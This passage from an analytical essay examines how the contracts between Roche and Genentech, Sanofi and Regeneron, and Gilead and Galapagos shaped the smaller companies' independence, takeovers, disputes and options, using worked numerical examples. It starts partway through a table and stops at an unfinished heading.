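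| First negotiation | Genentech had to negotiate with Roche for three to six months before signing any important licensing or marketing deal |
| Roche's percentage | Roche could buy new shares at the market price to keep its percentage, and Genentech had to buy back shares before issuing more |
| Merger with Roche | Roche needed either a majority of the other shareholders' votes or a price that met a valuation by two investment banks |
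| Sale of Roche's stake | If Roche sold a majority stake, the other shareholders had to receive equivalent terms |

Roche's right to proportional board seats was the most important of these terms. In early 2009, the board had three directors from Roche, three independent directors and Levinson, so Roche had no majority. But Roche owned about 56% of the shares, and 56% of seven seats is 3.9, which was rounded up to four under the bylaws. Roche could therefore take control of the board whenever it asked. Until its new directors took their seats, the board could do nothing outside ordinary business without Roche's consent.

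The independent directors could not work for Roche or own much of it, but Roche could block candidates it disliked. It held two of the three seats on the committee that nominated independent directors, and a majority of that committee had to approve anyone Roche had not chosen.

Genentech gave many employees stock options, which meant issuing new shares, so it had to keep buying back existing ones to comply with the clause protecting Roche's ownership percentage. Under the agreement, running down Genentech's cash in this way did not count as a "substantial adverse economic impact". Genentech spent about $2.1 billion on repurchases in 2007 and 2008 combined, based on the quantities and average prices it reported, though it may have wanted to buy some of these shares anyway.

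The right of first negotiation could delay deals with other companies by up to six months. Roche also extended its marketing option from 2005 to 2015. Under the new terms, Roche could pay $10 million to delay its decision on whether to license a drug until the end of Phase III, when it would know much more about whether the drug worked. If it then took the licence, it had to pay 75% of the Phase III costs.

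### Protecting research or protecting the price

The merger test was the strongest protection for the new shareholders. Roche could merge with Genentech if it won a majority of the other shares voted, with no holder casting more than 5% of the votes. If it lost the vote, it could still go ahead by paying at least the average of the midpoints of two banks' valuation ranges. For example, if one bank valued Genentech at $90 to $110 a share and the other at $100 to $120, the midpoints would be $100 and $110, and Roche would have to pay at least $105 a share.

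The 1999 merger rule was much weaker than the one it replaced. In the 1990s, a merger outside Roche's option needed the support of both the independent directors and the other shareholders. From 1999, Roche could override the other shareholders as long as it paid a fair price. The limit on Roche's shareholding and the ban on proposing a merger were also gone.

The merger test and the clause on the sale of Roche's stake protected only what shareholders would receive. No clause in the Affiliation Agreement guaranteed Genentech's research budget or gave its scientists the final decision about their projects. Research was protected indirectly, because Roche did not have a majority on the board that approved the annual budget and because the marketing agreement let Genentech continue with drugs that Roche turned down. Roche could remove the first protection by asking for another director. Roche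 and Genentech could also amend the Affiliation Agreement without consulting the other shareholders.

### How independent was the research?

Genentech's managers wrote its strategic plan and decided which drugs to develop. Genentech stated in 2009 that Roche's role in its management had never gone beyond three directors, and that no Roche employee had been involved in running it day to day. Genentech was fighting a takeover at the time and had reason to stress its independence, but outsiders described the relationship similarly. In 2012, Xconomy's *Genentech, Roche Find New Balance Three Years Post-Merger* described Roche as having been "famously hands-off" before the takeover.

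The spending figures also suggest that Genentech directed its own research. In 2008 it spent $336 million on research for joint projects with Roche. It planned to spend $2.8 billion on all research and development in 2009, a fifth of its expected revenue. Most of its research therefore took place outside the joint projects, although Roche could still license the results for sale abroad.

Genentech's laboratories produced the cancer drugs Herceptin and Avastin and the eye drug Lucentis. Genentech also developed the cancer drug Rituxan with IDEC Pharmaceuticals, which had discovered it. According to CHEManager's *After Roche Merger, Biotech Tail Wags Big Pharma Dog* (2012), these four drugs were Roche's best-selling medicines in 2011 and made up 55% of its pharmaceutical sales. Roche therefore had a great deal to lose by disrupting the research, but the sales figures do not prove that independence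 produced the drugs, since Genentech also had excellent scientists and a rich owner.

Employees seem to have accepted the arrangement from the start. The Los Angeles Times reported that 1,200 of them cheered when managers announced the 1990 deal. But about 82% of employees owned shares, and Roche had just offered to buy half of those shares at a large premium.

### The takeover

In late 2007, Genentech's share price was about 25% below its high for the year, and Roche wanted to buy more shares on the market, but first it asked Genentech to change the Affiliation Agreement. The existing clause protected only the lowest percentage that Roche had held since 1999, so if Roche bought more shares, Genentech could later dilute Roche's stake back towards that level. Roche wanted Genentech to also protect any higher percentage it reached, and offered nothing in return.

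The independent directors refused in April 2008, saying that Genentech should be paid for something so valuable. According to Genentech, a Roche representative then warned of "consequences". Roche began preparing a takeover in mid-May.

On July 20, Roche's chairman, Franz Humer, telephoned Levinson and the three independent directors and said Roche would offer $89 a share, or $43.7 billion in total, for the rest of the company. (This price is not comparable with $82.50 because Genentech had split its shares several times since 1999.) Two days later, Humer told Levinson that Roche would probably pay less the longer a deal took.

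The board formed a special committee of the three independent directors, Charles Sanders, Debra Reed and Genentech co-founder Herbert Boyer, and promised not to approve a merger without the committee's recommendation. In August, its members concluded that $89 was far too low and told Humer that they were comfortable with Roche remaining a majority owner. Humer replied that the current ownership structure was unacceptable.

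The dispute over price was about Genentech's forecasts. Roche's bankers relied on a long-range plan from 2007, which Roche's directors had seen at a board meeting. In June 2008 Genentech had also given Roche ten years of projections on a routine form, without knowing that Roche was already working on a bid. The committee objected that the plan was out of date and that Genentech's plans were always cautious. Genentech's earnings per share for the five years to 2008 had beaten 24 of the 25 forecasts in earlier plans, by an average of 58%. Roche's board seats and its role as parent company gave it detailed knowledge of Genentech's finances before it made an offer, though they did not give it control.

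In December, the committee named $112 a share as a price it could support, but Roche did not make a counter-offer. By then, the financial crisis had pushed down share prices generally, and on January 30, 2009, Roche announced that it would bypass the committee and offer shareholders $86.50 a share directly. The offer was to close in March, a month before Genentech expected the results of C-08, a trial of whether Avastin could stop colon cancer from returning after surgery. Shareholders would have to decide without knowing whether the drug had a large new use.

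The committee urged the other shareholders to refuse Roche's offer, but it could not give them much security if they did. No other company could buy control of Genentech unless Roche agreed to sell. Roche had announced that it would take a majority of the board if the offer succeeded, and the bylaws let it do so even if the offer failed. Roche could then pay out Genentech's cash as dividends, or arrange deals between the companies that gave it many of the benefits of a merger. Its legal duties to the other shareholders limited how far it could go, but a shareholder might have to sue to enforce those duties.

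Roche raised its offer to $93 a share on March 6. The committee believed enough shareholders might accept for the offer to succeed, leaving the rest as minority owners of a company Roche controlled completely. Two days later, Sanders and Humer settled on $95. As part of the deal, Genentech agreed to waive the 1999 merger test, though the offer still required holders of most of the public shares to sell. Roche completed the purchase on March 26 for $46.8 billion.

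The committee's resistance won shareholders about $3.1 billion more than Roche had first offered. C-08 then failed, and In Vivo Blog (2009) reported that Roche's executives soon had to address what this meant for the deal. The shareholders probably did better by selling at $95 than by waiting. But the committee had always been willing to sell at the right price, and it had the authority only to seek a fair deal for Genentech's shareholders, not to insist that the company stay independent.

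Roche had several reasons to want full ownership by 2008. In the joint merger announcement, which Fierce Biotech published, the companies promised savings and higher earnings per share for Roche from the first year. Roche's rights to license new Genentech drugs abroad were also due to expire in 2015. The committee's bankers had pointed out that Genentech could then charge market rates for new products, but Roche's bankers did not want to discuss what those rates would be worth. Roche earned a large part of its income from Genentech's drugs, and the royalties it owed Genentech reached $1.5 billion in 2008. By buying the company, Roche avoided having to negotiate with a strong partner after 2015.

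### Genentech inside Roche

Humer repeatedly told Genentech during the takeover that he wanted to preserve the independence and culture of its research. Levinson worried about losing staff, and the committee approved bonuses for executives who stayed, including $8.7 million for him. Under the final deal, Genentech kept its name, a chief executive and a board, and its early research became a separate centre within Roche, known as gRED. Many influential employees still left, according to Genentech's own history of the takeover.

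Richard Scheller, who ran the research, stayed. In 2012, he told Xconomy he had more freedom than before, because he now reported to Roche's chief executive, Severin Schwan, an economist who left scientific decisions to him. Levinson, a scientist, had constantly discussed with him what to do next. Roche also protected Genentech's researchers from its spending cuts while eliminating 900 jobs at its own site in Nutley, New Jersey. Scheller had an obvious interest in praising his new boss, but the cuts suggest Roche valued Genentech's laboratories more than some of its own.

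After Roche took full ownership in 2009, Genentech had less independence in choosing partners. Each company named a contact for every disease area, and the two contacts decided together which company should pursue a deal that both wanted. Senior managers settled disagreements, and Roche's chief executive, Severin Schwan, had the final say, though one of the managers involved told Xconomy that no dispute had reached Schwan. James Sabry, who ran Genentech's partnering, said full ownership also let the company consider deal structures that might have been difficult when Roche was only a majority owner, such as an option to buy a smaller company outright.

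For years, Roche kept gRED separate from its other early research group, pRED, even though this sometimes meant paying for similar work twice. For instance, both groups developed drugs that direct immune cells against the same target on lymphoma cells, and regulators approved one from each. According to Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?*, Schwan told analysts that the two groups would merge only "over my dead body".

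Other parts of the separation between Roche and Genentech have weakened. The companies merged their partnering teams in 2018. After Schwan moved from chief executive to chairman, Genentech dissolved its cancer immunology group and combined its cancer research into one unit. Ira Mellman, who had led its cancer research since before the takeover, left. Oncology Pipeline presumed that Roche was behind the change but gave no direct evidence, and Genentech's own managers might have wanted it after several disappointing trials.

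gRED still existed in June 2026, when another reorganisation cost three of Genentech's vice presidents their jobs, among them the scientist Vishva Dixit. Dunleavy (2026), in *Genentech executes another round of layoffs, with 3 VPs axed*, reports that Genentech would not say how many other positions it was cutting. That October, Incorvaia (2026), in *‘We’re so close to the tech companies’*, described Genentech as a key source of research and development for Roche. It still had its own chief executive, Ashley Magargee.

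### Contract or self-interest?

The strongest evidence that Roche kept Genentech independent out of self-interest is that it changed so little when its contractual limits ended. From 1999 it could have taken a majority on Genentech's board at any time, but for nearly ten years it chose not to. It had also written the 1999 rules by itself, so it left board seats to others because it thought the concession worth making. Even after taking full ownership, Roche did not quickly absorb Genentech's research. This behaviour fits well with Roche's 1995 explanation that scientists worked better in an independent company with its own shares.

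The contracts probably mattered more in the early 1990s, when Genentech was weaker. A majority owner with control of the board might have reacted to Activase's slow sales by cutting research or replacing managers. Roche had only two directors and could not easily remove the others, so nobody can know whether it would have been as patient without those limits. The marketing agreement mattered throughout because it set out what Genentech could do when Roche turned down a drug. Genentech might have continued with Herceptin anyway, but under the agreement it did not have to persuade Roche first.

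Genentech's other shareholders also gave it some protection in its dealings with Roche, even after 1999. Roche could not simply order Genentech to sell it drugs cheaply, because that would have taken money from those shareholders, and the independent directors were there to object. This protection ended in 2009, and since then nobody outside Roche has had a financial stake in Genentech's independence.

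Roche's self-interest explains Genentech's freedom in research better than the contracts do, at least after 1999. The contracts did more for Genentech's shareholders and its commercial terms with Roche. Neither prevented Roche from buying the remaining shares once it decided that it would gain more from owning the whole company. A standstill agreement like the one Sanofi accepted at Regeneron would have restricted such a purchase, but Roche was Genentech's only shareholder when it wrote the rules in July 1999, so there was no other shareholder to ask for one.

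## Regeneron and Sanofi: a large shareholder bound not to seek control

In 2007, the French pharmaceutical company Sanofi bought shares in Regeneron, a biotechnology company in New York State, and agreed to pay for Regeneron's research on antibodies. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a particular molecule in the body, and some make good drugs. Unlike Roche, which owned most of Genentech, Sanofi stayed a minority shareholder and promised not to seek control. Sanofi sold nearly all its shares in 2020. Sanofi and Regeneron still sell drugs together, and in 2024 Regeneron sued Sanofi over the most successful one, Dupixent.

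### What each company brought

Regeneron signed an agreement with the drug company Aventis in 2003 to develop a cancer drug, and Sanofi inherited the agreement through a merger the next year. According to Regeneron's *Complaint* (2024), which opened its lawsuit, Sanofi was one of the world's ten largest pharmaceutical companies but lacked expertise in drugs made with living organisms. Regeneron had that expertise, along with mice genetically modified to produce human antibodies. The amount Sanofi agreed to pay makes this account believable, even though Regeneron had an interest in stressing how much Sanofi needed it.

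Regeneron (2009) published the research contract, with some figures removed, when the companies expanded the alliance. Sanofi had paid $85 million at the start. It also agreed to pay all the costs of discovering antibodies and preparing them for human trials, up to $75 million in 2008, $100 million in 2009 and $160 million a year from 2010 to 2017. These limits add up to $1.455 billion over ten years. Sanofi had to pay even for antibodies it later turned down. It also promised up to $30 million more to expand Regeneron's factory.

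In return, Sanofi got the right to opt in to antibodies that Regeneron discovered for the alliance. If it accepted one, the companies developed and sold the drug together under a separate licence contract. Sanofi paid most of the development costs of Dupixent in advance, so Regeneron did not have to find the money for its share before the drug went on sale. Sanofi has been recovering that share from Regeneron's profits on the joint drugs. The companies split the profits from Dupixent in the United States equally.

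Regeneron depended heavily on this money for its antibody research. It did not have to do more work than Sanofi paid for, so the programme would probably have shrunk without Sanofi. But the contract set the yearly limits far in advance, which made it harder for Sanofi to demand concessions before each payment. Sanofi could end the contract at will, in which case Regeneron would lose the funding but could take its antibody work to other companies.

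Until then, Regeneron had little freedom to choose partners. Before the end of 2017, it could not work on antibodies outside the alliance, either alone or with another company, except in some cases, such as antibodies Sanofi had refused. Sanofi only had to avoid the disease targets the alliance had chosen, and it could buy a competing antibody against one of those targets, although it then lost its rights to Regeneron's antibodies against that target.

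### Who chose the research

A joint research committee kept the list of targets, the molecules that the antibodies were meant to act on. Every January, Sanofi chose first and could add a set, confidential number of targets, and Regeneron then filled the remaining places. Sanofi could also exclude some of Regeneron's choices.

Regeneron ran the research itself. It decided how to design the work, when to start and stop projects, and how to divide its staff between them, as long as it followed the committee's priorities and did not neglect Sanofi's targets. It generally did not have to tell Sanofi about a target it was exploring until it put that target on the list, which limited Sanofi's chances to learn about Regeneron's early ideas and pursue them elsewhere.

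Each company sent at least three senior people to the committee but had only one vote, so the committee could act only when both companies agreed. If they had not agreed after 30 days, either could refer the matter to Regeneron's chief executive and Sanofi's head of research, who had another 30 days to settle it. If they could not, Regeneron's chief executive had the deciding vote on most questions. For example, if Sanofi wanted to prepare one antibody for trials and Regeneron preferred another, Regeneron could insist on its choice after about two months.

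Regeneron could not use its deciding vote to change the financial terms. Arbitrators settled disputes over whether the first development budget for a drug was reasonable. Both companies had to agree before Sanofi could do some of the research itself or before its share of the targets could change.

*Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) offers a general theory of why collaborations like this can last. Conventional theory predicts that a company exposed to hold-up will buy its partner, as in Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine. But Gilson and colleagues observe that many innovative companies contract with specialists instead, because they cannot keep up with every technology themselves. As the partners work together, each learns what the other can do. That knowledge would be hard to rebuild with someone else, which discourages each from taking advantage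 of the other.

The research committee gave Regeneron and Sanofi opportunities for this kind of learning. It met at least every quarter, and Regeneron sent Sanofi a written report before each regular meeting. But the contract also had terms that did not depend on mutual knowledge. Regeneron could eventually overrule Sanofi, and the exclusivity clause made it hard for Regeneron to leave. Sanofi had some informal power too, since Regeneron had little reason to insist on an antibody that Sanofi was likely to refuse.

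### The investor agreement

The companies signed an investor agreement in December 2007 and replaced it in January 2014. Regeneron (2014) reported that Sanofi then owned about 16% of its shares. The new agreement, attached to Regeneron's *Form 8-K* (2014), let Sanofi buy up to 30%.

The standstill covered much more than buying shares. Unless Regeneron invited it to, Sanofi could not call a shareholder meeting, propose a director the board had not approved, campaign for votes against the board, or support another company's takeover bid. It could not negotiate with anyone else about doing these things. It also could not ask Regeneron's board in writing to relax the standstill, a request that might have put pressure on the directors.

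These restrictions were to last until five years after both the 2003 agreement and the licence contract had ended. The licence contract generally continues until the companies stop developing and selling their joint drugs. Sanofi therefore could not end the alliance and immediately launch a takeover. The standstill would end early if Regeneron agreed to sell itself or recommended a takeover bid to its shareholders. It would also end if Regeneron issued shares that gave another company more than 10% of the votes without imposing a similar standstill on that company. The agreement therefore let Regeneron's board decide whether the company was for sale, and Sanofi could bid if it was.

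Sanofi also had to vote its shares as Regeneron's board recommended, except that it could vote freely on share issues of more than 20%, unusual share plans for staff, and closing the company down. It could vote on a takeover or merger by following the board or by splitting its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

Suppose shareholders have 100 million votes, of which Sanofi has 20 million. Critics of the management try to replace the directors, and the other shareholders vote 45 million to 35 million in the critics' favor. Sanofi has to support the board, so the directors keep their seats by 55 million votes to 45 million. Later, the other shareholders vote 50 million to 30 million for a merger. If Sanofi splits its votes in the same proportion, it casts 12.5 million for the merger and 7.5 million against, and the merger gets 62.5% support with or without Sanofi's votes.

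The voting agreement thus protected Regeneron's managers from other shareholders as well as from Sanofi. This protection could help them carry out long research projects, but it could also keep poor managers in their jobs.

A lock-up prevented Sanofi from selling its shares before December 20, 2020, without the approval of Regeneron's board. After that, it could generally sell no more than a million shares in three months outside an organised public offering, and it could not knowingly sell to anyone who would then own 5% or more of the company. Without these limits, Sanofi could have sold a large block to a rival that was free to seek control of Regeneron.

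Once its stake reached 20%, Sanofi could help choose one director. Both companies had to accept the candidate, who had to be independent of Regeneron and could never have worked for Sanofi as an officer, director, employee or paid consultant. Sanofi could not pay the director for serving, and the director had to sign a resignation letter that would take effect if Sanofi's stake fell too far. Sanofi also received some financial information from Regeneron, which it could use only to prepare its own accounts.

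### Why breaking the promise would be costly

If Sanofi broke the standstill, the lock-up or the voting agreement, Regeneron could end both the research and licence contracts immediately by written notice. Regeneron could also end the 2003 agreement if Sanofi broke the standstill. Sanofi would not lose its rights over a trivial breach of the 30% limit or an informal conversation that accidentally touched on a forbidden subject.

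The termination clause let Regeneron threaten to end the alliance. Without it, Regeneron would have had to rely on the courts, where it is hard to prove how much a company loses when a shareholder raises its stake from 30% to 35%. For example, if the larger stake would give Sanofi influence worth $1 billion and its rights to the joint drugs were worth $10 billion, Sanofi would be foolish to risk those rights for the extra influence.

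The clause would be less effective against a bid for the whole company. If Sanofi succeeded, it would own Regeneron and any rights Regeneron had taken back, although Regeneron's shareholders would probably demand a higher price because of those rights. The threat also worked only if Regeneron could afford to end the research contract, which in 2010 would have cost it up to $160 million a year. A richer Regeneron could have survived the loss more easily, so this kind of termination right is weakest when the junior partner most needs protection.

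### Sanofi sells its shares

The research contract expired in 2017, ending both Sanofi's funding and the broad exclusivity clause. In May 2020, Sanofi decided to sell most of its stake. It owned 23.2 million shares, or 21.0% of Regeneron's common stock, according to Sanofi's *Schedule 13D* (2020). This was about 20.6% of all Regeneron's shares. Sanofi sold 13 million of them in a public offering, and Regeneron bought another 9.8 million for $5 billion. Sanofi received about $11.6 billion in total and kept 400,000 shares, less than 1% of the company.

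The lock-up had seven months left, so Sanofi needed Regeneron's permission to sell. The companies changed the investor agreement at the same time.

| Term | After the sale |
|---|---|
| 30% ceiling and ban on seeking control | Continued unchanged |
| Duty to vote with the board | Continued for as long as Sanofi kept any of its remaining shares |
| Lock-up | Continued until December 2020, though Sanofi could use shares to pay some of its costs in the alliance |
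| Right to help choose a director | Ended, but the director Sanofi had helped choose could finish his term |
| Rights to information and to buy new shares | Ended |

The voting duty would normally have ended when Sanofi's stake fell below 5%. Regeneron kept it in place, though the 400,000 votes it covered made little difference. The standstill mattered more, because without it Sanofi could have sold its shares and later returned as a hostile bidder.

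Sanofi's stake was still well below the 30% ceiling when it sold, so the ceiling may not have changed what Sanofi did. The ban on seeking control may have mattered more, but nobody outside Sanofi can easily know whether it would have tried to take over Regeneron without the agreement.

### What else protected Regeneron

Regeneron's founders also have votes through a separate class of shares, Class A. Regeneron's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 1.8 million Class A shares and 103.9 million common shares as of January 2026. At ten votes each, the Class A shares would carry only about 15% of the total vote. They could help the founders in a close vote but could not stop a takeover that most other shareholders wanted.

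Regeneron's own products probably gave it more protection. By January 2014 it was selling drugs for eye diseases, colorectal cancer and a rare inflammatory condition, and it had another large partner, Bayer HealthCare. It was therefore less likely to run out of money if Sanofi cancelled a project. Regeneron (2026) credited its financial strength in 2025 to four "blockbuster" medicines, but some of that strength came from Dupixent, so Regeneron still partly depended on the alliance.

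Regeneron's cash also let it buy back a large part of Sanofi's stake in 2020. ALZA had bought back its partner's shares too, but only after years under that partner's formal control.

### The dispute over Dupixent

Dupixent treats eczema, asthma and several other diseases. Its annual U.S. sales grew from $776 million in 2018 to $8.8 billion in 2023. Sanofi negotiates discounts on the drug with pharmacy benefit managers, which bargain with drug makers for health insurers. Regeneron pays for half of these discounts through its share of the profits, but Sanofi would not let it read the contracts.

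Some of the contracts also covered drugs that belonged entirely to Sanofi. Regeneron gave an example of why this worried it. If Sanofi grants a combined $100 million discount on Dupixent and one of its own drugs, and assigns half to each, Regeneron pays $25 million. If Sanofi instead assigns 98% to Dupixent, Regeneron pays $49 million and Sanofi saves $24 million.

The licence contract prohibited Sanofi from disadvantaging Dupixent to help its other drugs, and promised Regeneron "full access to material information" about sales. According to Fierce Pharma's *Regeneron tangles with Sanofi over commercial transparency in long-running Dupixent collaboration*, Regeneron alleged that Sanofi withheld the discount contracts because it feared revealing information about its other drugs. Sanofi offered to show selected parts to outside auditors, which Regeneron considered inadequate. An incomplete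 audit in 2023 had already found that Sanofi owed Regeneron money, and the companies discovered a discount from 2021 that Sanofi had not reported.

Sanofi had a reason to favour its own drugs, since it kept all their profits. One of them, amlitelimab, might treat some of the same diseases as Dupixent. In 2023, Sanofi's chief executive, Paul Hudson, told investors that its wholly owned products "have to run faster than Dupixent at the end", though he also promised that Dupixent would remain a priority. Westfair Online pointed out that Regeneron's complaint did not accuse Sanofi of making deals that favoured its own drugs. Without seeing the contracts, Regeneron could not easily find out whether Sanofi had made such deals.

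The companies' joint steering committee discussed the problem at three meetings between October 2023 and September 2024 but could not resolve it. Regeneron's deciding vote over research did not help, because the dispute was about whether Sanofi had broken the licence contract. The standstill did not help either, since Sanofi was not trying to take control. Regeneron sued in November 2024.

The lawsuit is evidence against a strong version of Gilson and colleagues' theory. After 17 years of joint work on antibodies, each company knew a great deal about the other's abilities, but Regeneron still did not trust Sanofi to divide the discounts fairly. Regeneron had not learned from the joint research what happened in Sanofi's price negotiations. The theory does help explain why Regeneron asked the court for access to the contracts instead of trying to end a very profitable alliance.

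The companies settled the lawsuit in October 2026 as part of a larger deal. KSL's *Sanofi expands Regeneron partnership with up to $8 billion deal* reports that Hudson had tried and failed to expand the alliance before Belén Garijo replaced him in May. Both companies had a reason to find new drugs together because Dupixent is due to lose patent protection in 2031.

Sanofi agreed to pay $1 billion immediately, and up to $7 billion more if four new antibodies meet their goals. The companies will share costs and profits equally, according to their joint statement, published by 24matins as *Sanofi et Regeneron élargissent leur Alliance mondiale avec plusieurs anticorps immunologiques* (2026). Regeneron also received an option to join the development of lunsekimig, a Sanofi drug, so this time the smaller company can wait for the results of late-stage trials in a lung disease before deciding whether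 to take part.

Regeneron had far more to offer in 2026 than in 2007, when Sanofi paid $85 million upfront and funded years of research in exchange for options on antibodies that did not yet exist. This time, Sanofi paid $1 billion at signing for a half share in four antibodies that Regeneron had already invented. But Sanofi will again lead sales, and the profit split on Dupixent stays the same. The companies announced that they had resolved their dispute but did not say whether Regeneron would be allowed to see the discount contracts.

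## Galapagos and Gilead: protected from takeover, tied by options

In July 2019, the American drug company Gilead Sciences agreed not to seek control of the Belgian biotechnology company Galapagos for ten years, a promise much like Sanofi's to Regeneron. Gilead, a large shareholder in Galapagos, also paid it about $5 billion and received options on nearly every drug it would develop. Galapagos stayed independent, but by late 2025 it had about €3 billion in the bank, very few drugs, and a new chief executive who wanted to renegotiate the options.

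### The 2019 deal

In an earlier deal, Gilead agreed to pay $300 million for a licence to Galapagos's arthritis drug filgotinib and to buy $425 million of Galapagos shares (Gilead, 2016).

Under the much larger deal described in Gilead (2019), Gilead would pay $3.95 billion upfront and another $1.1 billion for new Galapagos shares, at €140.59 each, 20% above their recent average price. This would raise its stake from about 12% to 22%, and Galapagos planned to issue warrants, or rights to buy new shares, that could raise the stake to 29.9%. The standstill barred Gilead from exceeding that level or trying to acquire Galapagos, with limited exceptions. Gilead could also nominate two directors. In April 2021, the companies extended a lock-up on Gilead's Galapagos shares to 2024, according to 1stOncology's *Extension of lock-up period in Gilead-Galapagos collaboration agreement* (2021).

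Galapagos kept control of its early research. It would pay for and run every project alone until the end of Phase II trials. Gilead could then take an exclusive licence to the drug outside Europe for $150 million. If it did, the companies would share the remaining development costs equally, and Gilead would pay a royalty of 20% to 24% on its sales. Two drugs already in later trials had their own terms.

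The options extended to drugs that did not yet exist. Galapagos had six drugs in human trials in 2019 and more than 20 in earlier research, and Gilead also got options on anything else Galapagos took into trials over the next ten years. If a drug was still in trials when the ten years ended, Gilead would have up to three more years to decide whether to use its option.

Fierce Biotech's *Gilead inks $5B upfront deal to gain broad access to Galapagos' pipeline* concluded that the deal "effectively safeguards the independence of Galapagos" for ten years. There had been steady talk of a takeover, but Galapagos wanted to become a midsized European drug company with its own products. The deal gave it time and money to do that, and Galapagos kept the European rights to its future drugs. Willams (2019), in *Gilead and Galapagos in Multi-billion Linkup*, reported that market watchers saw the deal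 as an alternative to buying Galapagos outright.

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the deal was good for Gilead because it gave Gilead options on Galapagos's whole pipeline without the expense of an acquisition. If Gilead could get Galapagos's best drugs without owning the company, it gave up fairly little by promising not to buy it. The options probably discouraged other bidders too, because Galapagos had already promised Gilead first choice of its drugs in most of the world.

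### From inventing drugs to buying them

The research went badly. By December 2020, Gilead (2020) had concluded that, without substantial new trials, American regulators were unlikely to approve the dose of filgotinib it needed to compete in the United States. Galapagos took over the drug in Europe, with payments from Gilead, and transferred the business to another company, Alfasigma, in January 2024. The 2019 deal had set separate terms for two later-stage drugs, one for lung scarring and one for osteoarthritis. Both had left Galapagos's pipeline by mid-2026.

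Paul Stoffels, who founded Galapagos, returned to run it in 2022 and moved it into CAR-T cell therapy, in which doctors give patients immune cells altered in a laboratory to attack their cancer. In January 2025, Galapagos announced that it would split in two and lay off 40% of its staff. It would keep the cell therapies and put €2.45 billion, about three quarters of its cash, into a new company that would buy drugs with good early results in patients.

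Gilead agreed to return its rights to the drugs that Galapagos kept, in exchange for royalties, but it retained its options on the new company's drugs. According to *Gilead in its entry into and amendment of agreements with Galapagos NV*, a summary by Gilead's law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the option agreement would apply to the new company and cease to apply to Galapagos. The options would therefore have moved to the new company along with most of the money.

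### Why the options discouraged purchases

In late 2025, Henry Gosebruch, whom Galapagos hired to run the new company, described the problem in Fierce Biotech's *'Gilead wants us to rebuild'*. He said the US rights to most drugs in mid- or late-stage trials were worth far more than $150 million. Anyone selling such a drug would expect the price to include their full value, but Galapagos could expect only $150 million for them from Gilead.

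Here is an example with invented numbers. A startup offers Galapagos a drug for $400 million, and a Phase II trial will cost another $100 million. If the trial succeeds, other drug companies would pay $600 million for the US rights, on the same royalty and cost-sharing terms as Gilead. The European rights and the future royalties are worth $200 million together. (For simplicity, the drug has no value in other countries.)

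| If the trial succeeds | Company without Gilead's option | Galapagos |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for US rights | $600 million | $150 million |
| European rights and royalties | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cost of the trial | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Most it could pay without making a loss | $700 million | $250 million |

Another buyer could pay the startup's price of $400 million and make $300 million, while Galapagos would lose $150 million at the same price. If the trial failed, Gilead could decline the drug and Galapagos would lose the whole $500 million.

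The startup would have little reason to sell to Galapagos, because other bidders could offer much more. It might also want part of its payment to depend on later sales, and that part would then depend on how well Gilead sold the drug. Partnerships would also be difficult, because a drug company that wanted the US rights would have to wait until the end of Phase II to find out whether it could have them, and could then choose only among the drugs Gilead had turned down.

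The options did less harm when Galapagos invented its own drugs. If it discovered the drug in the example and spent $100 million taking it through Phase II, it would receive payments, royalties and European rights worth $350 million. Some of that would have to cover drugs that failed, but research could still be profitable. Galapagos had signed an agreement that suited a research company, and then tried to switch to buying other companies' drugs.

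The $150 million fee also understates what Gilead paid. Part of the $3.95 billion was an advance payment for the options, and if Gilead had licensed 20 drugs, the advance would have come to almost $200 million for each. But Galapagos had that money whether or not it bought another drug, so the advance did not make a new purchase any more worthwhile.

A company can therefore be protected from takeover without being free to choose its projects. The standstill limited what Gilead could do as a shareholder, and it worked, since Gilead never took control. But it did not affect what Galapagos could earn from a project. Gilead did not need to veto a purchase if the options had already made it unprofitable for Galapagos.

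### The split, the sale and the wind-down

In May 2025, Galapagos dropped the split, citing "regulatory and market developments". Gosebruch later told Fierce Biotech that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had raised questions about the new company's structure that were unrelated to its business. Stoffels had just announced his retirement, and the board asked Gosebruch, who was two weeks into his job, to run Galapagos instead.

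In July, Gilead gave Galapagos back the worldwide rights to its cell therapies. Fierce Biotech reported that, in return, Galapagos would owe Gilead a royalty of less than 10% on sales of any approved cell therapy, or on the proceeds if it sold the business. The return of these rights made the business easier to sell, because a buyer would not have to offer Gilead the drugs first.

Gosebruch approached all the large companies interested in cell therapy, and none seriously considered buying the business. Takeda and Novo Nordisk were leaving the field that year. Nobody wanted to buy this part of Galapagos even after Gilead had given up its options, which is evidence that the options were not its main problem.

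In October 2025, Galapagos announced that it intended to close the business. The board began the wind-down in January 2026, after consulting employee representatives in Belgium and the Netherlands. Galapagos (2026) expected the wind-down to affect about 365 employees and to close sites in Leiden, Basel, Princeton, Pittsburgh and Shanghai. *Lakefront gibt den Verkauf präklinischer CAR-T-Programme an Armed Cell Therapeutics bekannt*, a 2026 German trade report, describes the later sale of a small part of the business, its preclinical CAR-T programmes, to the Belgian company Armed Cell Therapeutics. By then, the wind-down was largely complete.

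### Why Galapagos could not return the cash

Many biotechnology companies in Galapagos's position closed in 2025 and gave their remaining money to their shareholders. Galapagos's shareholders had reason to want the same, because at the end of June 2025 the company held about €47 in cash and investments per share, but the shares traded at €23.76. Closing the company would have used up some of the cash, through severance pay for example, but probably not half.

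Gosebruch explained that closing the company would require 75% of the votes under Belgian rules, and that Gilead, with 25% of the shares, had no interest in it. If there were 100 votes and Gilead cast its 25 against the proposal, support from all the other shareholders would come to exactly 75%. If the holder of a single share didn't vote, the proposal would get 74 of 99 votes, or 74.7%, and fail. Gilead could therefore block the proposal in practice with a stake well below the 29.9% ceiling.

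The standstill did not help here, because Gilead could vote no without buying shares or seeking control. A voting agreement like Sanofi's might not have helped either, because that agreement let Sanofi vote as it liked on closing Regeneron down.

Gilead also had different interests from the other shareholders. If Galapagos had paid out all €3 billion, Gilead would have received about €750 million and its options would have been worthless. If Galapagos bought more drugs, all shareholders would share the risk, but only Gilead could license the successful ones for $150 million each. Gilead may still have been right that rebuilding Galapagos would create more value than closing it, and it had its own money at stake.

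### The agreement of March 2026

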